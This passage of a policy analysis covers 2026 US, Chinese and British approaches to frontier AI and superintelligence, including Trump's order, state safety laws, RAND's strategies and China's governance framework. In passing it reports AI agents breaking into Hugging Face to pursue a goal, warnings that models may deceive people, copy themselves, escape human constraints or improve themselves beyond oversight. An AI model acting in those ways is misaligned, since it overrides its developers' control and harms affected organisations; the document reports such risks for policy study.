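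The main change was that officials had 30 days, down from 90, to examine a model early. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo from the lobbying firm BGR to its clients, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance called this a minor win for the technology industry and for Sacks. Companies still feared that a voluntary scheme would later become compulsory.

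The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a three-step scheme. First, a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. Second, the developer may give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Third, the developer may work with officials to choose those partners, which could include operators of power grids and hospitals that need to repair their software before attackers can use the model against them.

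This was a change of course for Trump, who had revoked President Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump's scheme is voluntary, but Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) rightly calls it a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted most proposals it thought might slow AI. The law firm attributes the change to the arrival of new frontier models.

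Trump's order still defines danger narrowly. It would not cover a model that could automate AI research but was poor at hacking, although Chan and colleagues fear automated research most. Trump also justified the order as a way to strengthen "global AI dominance". He could accept oversight aimed at cyberattacks without giving up the vision of winning, because a rival's hackers threaten both American hospitals and the American lead in AI.

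### "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that US government documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence". As Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, he thought the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and hoped other countries would follow. He said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", though he also said "we have to be careful".

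Trump compared warnings that AI might kill everyone to the "hoax" of climate change, and claimed that the same people had made both predictions. He then rejected any international attempt to control AI as a "globalist scheme" (RTL Today, *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

Three days before announcing the name, Trump had asked his followers on two social networks to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. "Superior" won with about 41% on both, out of some 290,000 votes in all, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). He then ran a second poll without "Supreme", which "Superior" was also leading. The name he announced had not been an option in either poll.

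"Superintelligence" already had the meaning Bostrom gave it, and Walker could not establish whether Trump intended that meaning. If he did not, a federal document about "Super Intelligence" might concern a tax chatbot. Anyone searching such documents for American policy on superintelligence will find everything the government does with AI. A promise to win "Super Intelligence" is also ambiguous, since the United States could keep it by selling more software or by building a machine that outthinks its operators. Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, wrote that the United States would "look to advance superintelligence", which most specialists would take to mean building such a machine.

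Translation makes this worse. The Japanese edition of the news agency AFP, in *トランプ氏、AIを「超知能」に改称* (2026), translated the label as 超知能, the ordinary Japanese word for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Japanese readers therefore don't see even the small hint of a difference that the space gives in the English spelling.

The renaming also has uncertain legal force. Tech Times UK notes that a speech does not by itself change the formal name, and American statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence". Officials nevertheless adopted the new name at once, using it throughout a briefing on Trump's summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Friday.

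The next day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported the same reply. But the spokesperson kept using the term "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. China thus avoided a quarrel over vocabulary without adopting the American name or the vision behind it.

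Shortly before the speech, Trump had also called for an "AI Force", a name that recalls the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. When he spoke at the UN it was still a proposal, and its visible effect had been what Walker calls a mad dash among people hoping to become Trump's next AI adviser. As of September 2026, unlike the Action Plan, it lacked the institutional backing that an imaginary needs.

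### The case for acceleration

The case for building AI as fast as possible is much stronger than Trump's comparison with climate change. About 60 million people die every year. If faster AI research made treatments that prevent 1% of those deaths available a year sooner, it would save about 600,000 lives. If research went more slowly, nobody could identify the people who died as a result. Economic growth is another reason to move fast, since richer countries can spend more on health, education and defence.

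Nuclear power is the best precedent for this argument. After Three Mile Island, American utilities cancelled reactors and kept burning coal, and air pollution from coal has killed far more Americans than their reactors have. Caution about nuclear power caused some of these deaths, but officials did not count them because the victims died of ordinary diseases.

The second part of the case is that if the United States slows down and China does not, the dangerous systems will still arrive, but a less accountable government will control them and decide what other countries may do with them. The Action Plan adds that American models preview what adversaries will soon possess. On this view, leading the race is itself a safety measure, because defenders see each danger first and have time to prepare. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to keep the American lead for related reasons.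 His *The AI Balance of Power* grants that superintelligence may not come soon, but argues that if it arrived within three to five years, as many laboratory leaders expect, it would transform geopolitics. He thinks the government needs strong relations with the laboratories and rules that support innovation.

Accelerationists also doubt forecasts of catastrophe, and GPT-2 is a good example for them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of this language model for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. A 2019 law based on that fear would have obstructed useful products to prevent a harm that did not come. In Paris in February 2025, Vance similarly argued that heavy regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology.

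The Action Plan itself says that slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, limits the benefits of AI more than a lack of models does. If this is right, most of the near-term medical and economic benefit would come from spreading existing systems, and slowing frontier development would do less harm than the first argument implies. It would do more harm if only much stronger systems can find the cures.

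The argument about rivals depends on the benefits of a lead. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that winning the race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless a country knows how it will convert better AI into results. Chan and colleagues point out that a decisive lead could also tempt a rival to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of the same risk and proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption. It bases this proposal on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave both superpowers less reason to launch one.

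The weakest part of Trump's own case for acceleration is his doubt about forecasts. His figure of 12 years comes from a 2018 report by UN climate scientists on how fast emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. They did not predict that everyone would be dead, and the planet has warmed since, not cooled as Trump said. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a better reason to doubt forecasts, but one mistake about a weak model is little evidence about agents that have already broken into another company. The remaining case for acceleration is mainly that catastrophe is unlikely enough, or distant enough, for the gains to outweigh it.

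### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes these events as government licensing in practice.

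Trump's order had stated only that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That clause does not limit export law, a separate authority that Congress gave the government to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Within two weeks, the government had used export law to make voluntary oversight compulsory, as the industry had feared.

This departed from the promise to leave developers alone, but less clearly from the promise to win. A government that treats AI as a source of national dominance has good reason to control who gets the strongest models, as it already does with chips. Visions of a race can therefore produce strict controls, but in this case the controls applied to two models from one company, and the public had no standard for judging whether the Commerce Department was right or predicting which model would be next. The administration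 also refused to release details of its testing scheme, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

People who want America to win have reason to dislike this too. Segal warns that if the government oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories, or makes them political, it will slow innovation and weaken foreign trust in American technology. A foreign hospital that loses access to a model overnight because of a decision in Washington may choose a Chinese model it can run on its own computers. A published rule would carry less of that risk because customers could anticipate it.

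### California, New York and Illinois

Meanwhile, three states wrote public rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. The Action Plan, published later that month, conceded in its advice on funding that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. In December Trump went further, ordering the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

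California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models inside the company. This last duty comes closest to addressing the concern about automated research, and Trump's order contains no equivalent.

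New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for the developers it covers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company of that size, so the law's effect will depend more on publicity and the state's follow-up than on the fine.

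Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the other two laws, a company mostly describes its own conduct. An auditor can compare that description with what the company did, which would matter in a case like METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold.

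These laws have effects well beyond the three states, because anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California, and most leading American developers have their headquarters there. The governors had not rejected the national vision. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as proof that California could protect the public and keep its AI industry growing. The states and Trump disagreed over whether safety rules would make the United States lose its lead.

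### RAND's strategy for an uncertain future

RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, starts from the possibility that nobody yet knows which strategy is right. Its 2026 paper *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that the government can change course later. The strategy aims to secure both American advantage and humanity's "survival with agency". Clark (2026) summarises the paper in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 473*.

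The researchers compare seven pure strategies. A 2025 RAND paper by Mazarr and Agachi, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, had compared six.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress rivals | One country can gain a decisive lead and keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Countries can cooperate and check each other |
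| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing, incident reports and recovery plans | People and advanced AI can coexist |
| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | Danger is close and countries can agree on restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Danger is close and a state can suppress others' programmes |
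| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid improvement produce safety | Danger is distant, or delay is the greater danger |

The researchers do not choose because, as the last column shows, the choice depends on five open questions: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether a lead can be decisive, and whether one state can suppress another's work. Reasonable officials disagree on all five, and new evidence could change the answer to any of them within a year.

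Freedom of Action therefore consists of investments that would be useful under several answers. The researchers want more spending on AI safety and on preparing society for disruption. They want the government to know what the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad can do and where the computing power is, and to develop technology that could verify a future agreement. They also propose rebuilding the national security agencies for AI and making emergency plans for officials, companies and citizens.

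Clark thinks the United States has so far chosen acceleration, and likens it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. He co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the debate, and "nothing" is too harsh given CAISI's tests and the interpretability programme. American policy is better described as acceleration at home combined with dominance abroad, because the government denies chips to rivals and has pulled two models from sale, whereas pure acceleration would leave the market alone.

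A problem with RAND's approach is that some options make others harder to pursue. Chip controls that support American dominance give China less reason to trust an offer of co-development, and a faster race leaves less time to arrange a moratorium. A government also cannot keep every option open indefinitely if AI research speeds up as Chan and colleagues expect. Verification tools conflict least with the other options because both co-development and a moratorium would need them. The Action Plan makes a modest start by backing chips that reveal their location to help officials catch smugglers. Inspectors could use the same feature to check whether a country was keeping to a treaty.

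## How Chinese state planners combine development with keeping AI under control

Chinese plans present AI mainly as a way to produce more and govern better, and officials have promised since 2017 to keep it under control while promoting its use. Their standard phrase, 统筹发展和安全, means planning development and safety together. The word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI 安全 may mean protection against hackers, faulty products, subversive content or machines that escape human control, and only the surrounding text shows which.

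### From the 2017 plan to the five-year plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its goals were for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). The plan lists AGI (通用人工智能) among topics for basic research and does not mention superintelligence. The State Council told officials to watch AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

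Analysts disagree about how much that one research topic reveals about China's interest in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American institute that studies China, argues that the term "new generation AI" included general intelligence from the start, and that President Xi Jinping's ambitions presuppose AGI even where he does not use the word. State funding provides firmer evidence. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes work at some 30 organisations in fields that the 2017 plan lists, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and concludes that China regards this work as a path to general AI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, found state-funded institutes that pursue AGI by letting algorithms learn in physical surroundings, with values that the Party has set in advance. Beijing clearly has some interest in AGI, but Jamestown's argument about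 Xi is weaker because the same reasoning could make almost any ambitious speech count as evidence.

The programme that now dominates Chinese AI policy, "AI Plus" (人工智能+), promotes the use of AI. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council issued detailed instructions for six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants uptake of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In schools, it wants AI in every part of teaching (黄, 2026, *智能技术与教育变革双重治理研究*). The instructions mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. The risks they list are opaque models, false answers and discrimination by algorithms, all of which could put people off using AI.

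The current five-year plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, runs to 2030 and continues the programme. Its central passage on AI, quoted in 红旗文稿's *人工智能越强,我们越需要什么* (2026), is about using China's data, factories and many practical settings to "deepen and expand" AI Plus and bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. That passage does not mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement either.

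红旗文稿 (Red Flag Manuscripts) belongs to the publisher of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. Its contributor Yang Jianlei interpreted the plan in Marxist terms, describing AI as a new tool of production and not "digital life" (数字生命). He thought that people who fear replacement by machines misunderstand the technology, and that this confusion could lead China into strategic misjudgement. He also acknowledged that China has plentiful electricity and every category of industry but still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced training chips. The state therefore has the same motive as Chinese firms to put applications before superintelligence.

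On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, which drafts these plans, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The State Council had put a draft AI law on its legislative agendas for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 agenda did not mention one. Neither new promise depends on a forecast about superintelligence, but the life-cycle standards could matter a great deal for self-improving AI because they could apply during training, before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

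China's AI Plus meets Jasanoff's definition of a sociotechnical imaginary about as well as any AI vision does. Leaders perform it in public, ministries and provinces have targets to meet, and it envisions an "intelligent society" by 2035. It resembles South Korea's "atoms for development" more than it resembles anything in Washington's plans. There are no comparable targets for controlling AI, which officials discuss mostly in other kinds of documents.

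### How much authority a Chinese text carries

Foreign commentators often quote a speech, a technical framework and a newspaper interview as though each were "China's position". They carry different authority.

| Kind of text | Example | Who must obey it | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or ministerial regulation | The 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies, under threat of penalties | What the state enforces |
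| State Council plan; five-year plan | AI Plus | Officials, who write their own plans to match | What the state funds and rewards |
| Speech by Xi | Shanghai, July 2026 | Officials and Party members, though it sets them few specific tasks | The direction of policy |
| Guidance from a standards committee | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody by law | What regulators may ask for next |
| Essay in a Party journal | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Nobody | What editors think the Party can say |
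| Interview with a scientist | Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily* | Nobody | What views the Party lets readers hear |

This ranking of documents is approximate. A plan can lapse quietly, and a speech by Xi can change what a regulator does within weeks. A low-ranking text can also matter a good deal if its wording later appears in a higher-ranking one, so it is useful to track who adopts a phrase over time.

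### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think, how to keep decisions safe when algorithms help make them, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit as the gap between countries grows. Officials now call these the four "questions of the times" (时代之问).

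In his most widely repeated line, Xi compared AI to a 千里马, the horse of Chinese legend that covers a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and asked that it run both fast and steadily. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had warned the Security Council that AI could become a runaway horse and that people must be able to press a stop button.

In the same speech, Xi called for constant improvements to measures "to forestall loss of control". The sentence appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates a longer passage in which Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under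 human control". He distinguished "endogenous" risks (内生风险), which arise inside the technology, from "derivative" risks (衍生风险), which arise from its effects on society.

MIRI's quotations are accurate, but it chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate, and they don't reflect the balance of the whole speech. Control was part of the second of Xi's four points. The others concerned open innovation, exchange between civilisations and a better system of global governance. Two days later, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website with the horse line as its title, said that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is recklessness. It listed the risks as biased algorithms, filter bubbles and abuse of data, and did not mention machines escaping control.

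On 24 July the same website published 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"?*, an essay about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. 钟言 compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the examination hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers, and explains how a system with no ill will can do harm by pursuing a single goal. The essay reports a growing view that loss of control (失控) is a real risk, but concludes that the world must on no account refuse to develop AI. 钟言 considers European regulation too strict for innovation and American policy too careless about safety, and cites the break-in as proof of American carelessness.

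### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official text on loss of control. China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) has updated it every September since 2024, and version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared that version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

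The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published within two months of Xi's Shanghai speech, opens with a whole sentence from the speech, without quotation marks, and promises to answer his four questions. The committee then adds a point that is missing from the passages of the speech that Party media quote most. It writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). Whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". The term 自我递归提升 is a close variant of 递归自我改进, the usual translation of "recursive self-improvement", and almost certainly means the same thing.

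In version 1.0, the committee had already listed as a future risk AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. In 2026 it described self-acceleration as already visible. One of its five governing principles is now "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控).

But the committee calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance, and preventing risk its starting point and purpose. Most of the practical advice concerns familiar problems. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 1.0 dealt mainly with risks inside AI systems and in their use, while version 2.0 gave more attention to effects on jobs and ethics. According to Wen, version 3.0 concentrates on agents because their actions on a network can now cause harm in the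 physical world. A long appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents.

In the same interview, 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理,再升级!* (2026), Wen said that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard for measuring companies. The committee proposes that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official of the Cyberspace Administration, conceded that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails still lagged (央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). If testing for these known faults is incomplete, testing for recursive self-improvement is probably further off.

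The framework appeared in the same week as an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay, published on 12 September, called for slowing the development of new models. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and the nationalist *Global Times* called it a Cold War script. The state news agency carried the ministry's reply on 14 September, the same day that TC260 published its own warning about AI that improves itself.

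Amodei wrote that America's ability to slow AI development depended on its lead over the Chinese Communist Party, and he asked for tighter chip controls to preserve that lead. According to Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Chinese officials responded to the attack and mostly ignored the proposal to slow down. Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but some influential policy advisers told them privately that they were interested in pacing AI development. These private remarks to two American researchers are weak evidence of what the government will do, but better evidence than a press conference of what its advisers think.

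Officials may also care more about a nearer danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's first fear is people using AI to tear society apart. That would fit the broad meaning of 安全, which covers both safety and security, and China's binding rules support her argument.

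### Superintelligence in the Party press

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* (人民日报), the Party's official newspaper, published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The headline, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), means "Why is the whole world paying attention to superintelligence (超级人工智能)?" China Daily published excerpts in English the following month in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

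Zeng defined superintelligence as a life-like entity whose intelligence surpasses that of people in every respect. He expected it to develop consciousness, which most definitions, including Bostrom's, do not require. He argued that even a slight mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error. He thought that training models on human feedback, the usual way of teaching them values, would probably fail at that level, and hoped superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition for itself. Zeng wanted safety to be the "first priority" in developing superintelligence, while TC260 uses that phrase for development. He said it was better to slow down a little than to risk an irreversible situation.

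These views were not new for Zeng, who had signed the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause, but their appearance in the Party's newspaper, with a staff commentator asking the questions, was new. China Daily still added that the views were not necessarily its own, and five months later 红旗文稿 published Yang's argument that AI is a tool and nothing like a living thing. Academics disagree just as openly. At a forum of the conference that Xi opened, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai presented *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the risk from artificial superintelligence as existential and criticises the view of AI as a mere instrument as short-sighted. The Party has not settled on a single account of what superintelligence is, and for now it lets writers argue about it.

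The strongest statement came on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance, 青原 (Qing Yuan) (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

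According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Specialists more often translate Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb exploding. 爆发 is used for a volcano erupting, a war breaking out, and the Cambrian explosion. On its own, 智能爆发 could describe a boom in AI products, but the rest of the sentence rules that out, since a boom in products would not develop goals of its own.

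### Two readings of the *Qiushi* essay

There is a case that the warning about human survival *Qiushi* printed in November marks a shift in policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. It followed Xi's remarks in July about forestalling loss of control and a statement by TC260 in September that AI was accelerating its own progress. On 27 November the journal's website published the part of the essay that contains the warning as a separate article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors did not treat it as a slip. The timing may have been deliberate, since the essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, although nobody has shown that the two were connected.

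The essay may instead express the view of the journal or its author. The byline gives no post or institution, and Party publications often use pen names. The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay covers issues Chinese diplomats regularly raise, such as American export controls and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries.

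The proposals don't match the warning either. 青原 recommends better tools for detecting risks, red lines, and respect for each country's right to regulate in its own way. The essay suggests that governments build trust by first working together on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. An official who believed that an intelligence explosion was close would be unlikely to start there. 青原 does not call for slower development and asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

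The second reading fits the evidence better for now. *Qiushi* has made it acceptable for officials to write about AI as a threat to human survival, which helps those who already worry about it, but no ministry has yet told developers to do anything about it. A change of policy would appear higher up the table, such as Xi using the phrase himself or the promised AI law giving companies duties concerning automated research. Few Chinese company leaders speak of losing control, so such a duty would surprise most of them.

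### CnAISDA

China's counterpart to CAISI and Britain's AISI is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In English it calls itself the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and describes it as a research network. It presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025 at the international AI summit in Paris. (MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, the month in which Carnegie published a study of it.)

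Its leaders are more worried about superintelligence than China's state planners are. They include Zeng; Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua; and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models become intelligent enough. Zeng told an American panel in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

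CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a place to meet foreign safety institutes, and gives those institutes a point of contact in China. It has no legal power to demand access to a company's model or delay a release. Its members advise the government and their laboratories test models, so they may influence the standards that the planning agency has promised. They would do so by persuasion, much as METR influences Anthropic.

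### What the binding rules cover and leave out

China has compulsory AI rules, and in one respect they are stricter than anything in the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Under a national standard, companies are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions. The risks include content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

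These rules apply when a developer offers a model to the public, and the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model to build a better one without filing anything under the measures. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use.

Some Chinese rules address the risks of advanced AI. Under research ethics rules that took effect in December 2023, organisations working on sensitive AI must set up an ethics committee, and an outside panel must also review highly autonomous decision systems intended for situations that endanger safety or health. In 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it set no test for those abilities.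 An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities.

Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, praised version 3.0 of the framework for naming loss of control, but said that compulsory rules would become more important as agents spread. He also argued for slowing down without stopping. His interview, 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒:AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类,我们该怎么办?* (2026), ran on a state-owned Shanghai news site six weeks after the foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Chinese editors evidently object less to calls for a slowdown that don't attack China.

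Whether China adopts compulsory rules may depend as much on its leaders' confidence as on their fear. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a cycle since 2017 in which leaders tend to tighten control over AI when they judge the country's technology and economy to be strong, and relax it when they think China is falling behind. On this account, the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese models explains the firmer language of 2026 better than any new belief about superintelligence, and another round of American chip controls could weaken the promised law. In July, regulators were already considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk. Such limits would protect a national asset, but they would not require laboratories to report when their models begin designing their successors.

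## What governments without a leading lab say: Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India

The companies closest to building superintelligence are American and Chinese, so other governments have to influence the technology from outside. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. The European Union has Mistral, whose head rejects the goal of AGI, and Japan has SoftBank, whose largest investment is in OpenAI. South Korea and India want their own models but have none at the frontier. All five signed the same declaration on AI safety in November 2023, but their policies have since diverged widely.

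### Britain, from Bletchley to Burnham

A week before he hosted that meeting, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely through "super intelligence". In the same speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead, he founded AISI, a public body to test models and study their risks. British governments have mostly continued to talk openly about the danger and fund scientists to measure it, while delaying legislation.

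The meeting took place at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked as codebreakers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of risk, but they did not mention superintelligence or self-improvement. They gave developers of such models a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also agreed that each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances, so a government could sign without promising to change any of its laws.

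The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but introduced no bill. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Fortune (2025) saw a similarity to the position of the US government, which was then urging other governments to be less cautious about AI, and quoted Kyle's hope that the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Critics could fairly call the change a retreat on bias but not on loss of control, because Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them.

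Andy Burnham went much further on 30 November 2026, when he told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" and asked all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He was responding to a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before, which Self (2026) quotes at length in *Burnham*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" how far AI could outrun human oversight, but warned that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it was already under way.

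Burnham thinks elected governments should shape the future of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should be used for purposes such as medicine and kept away from bad actors.

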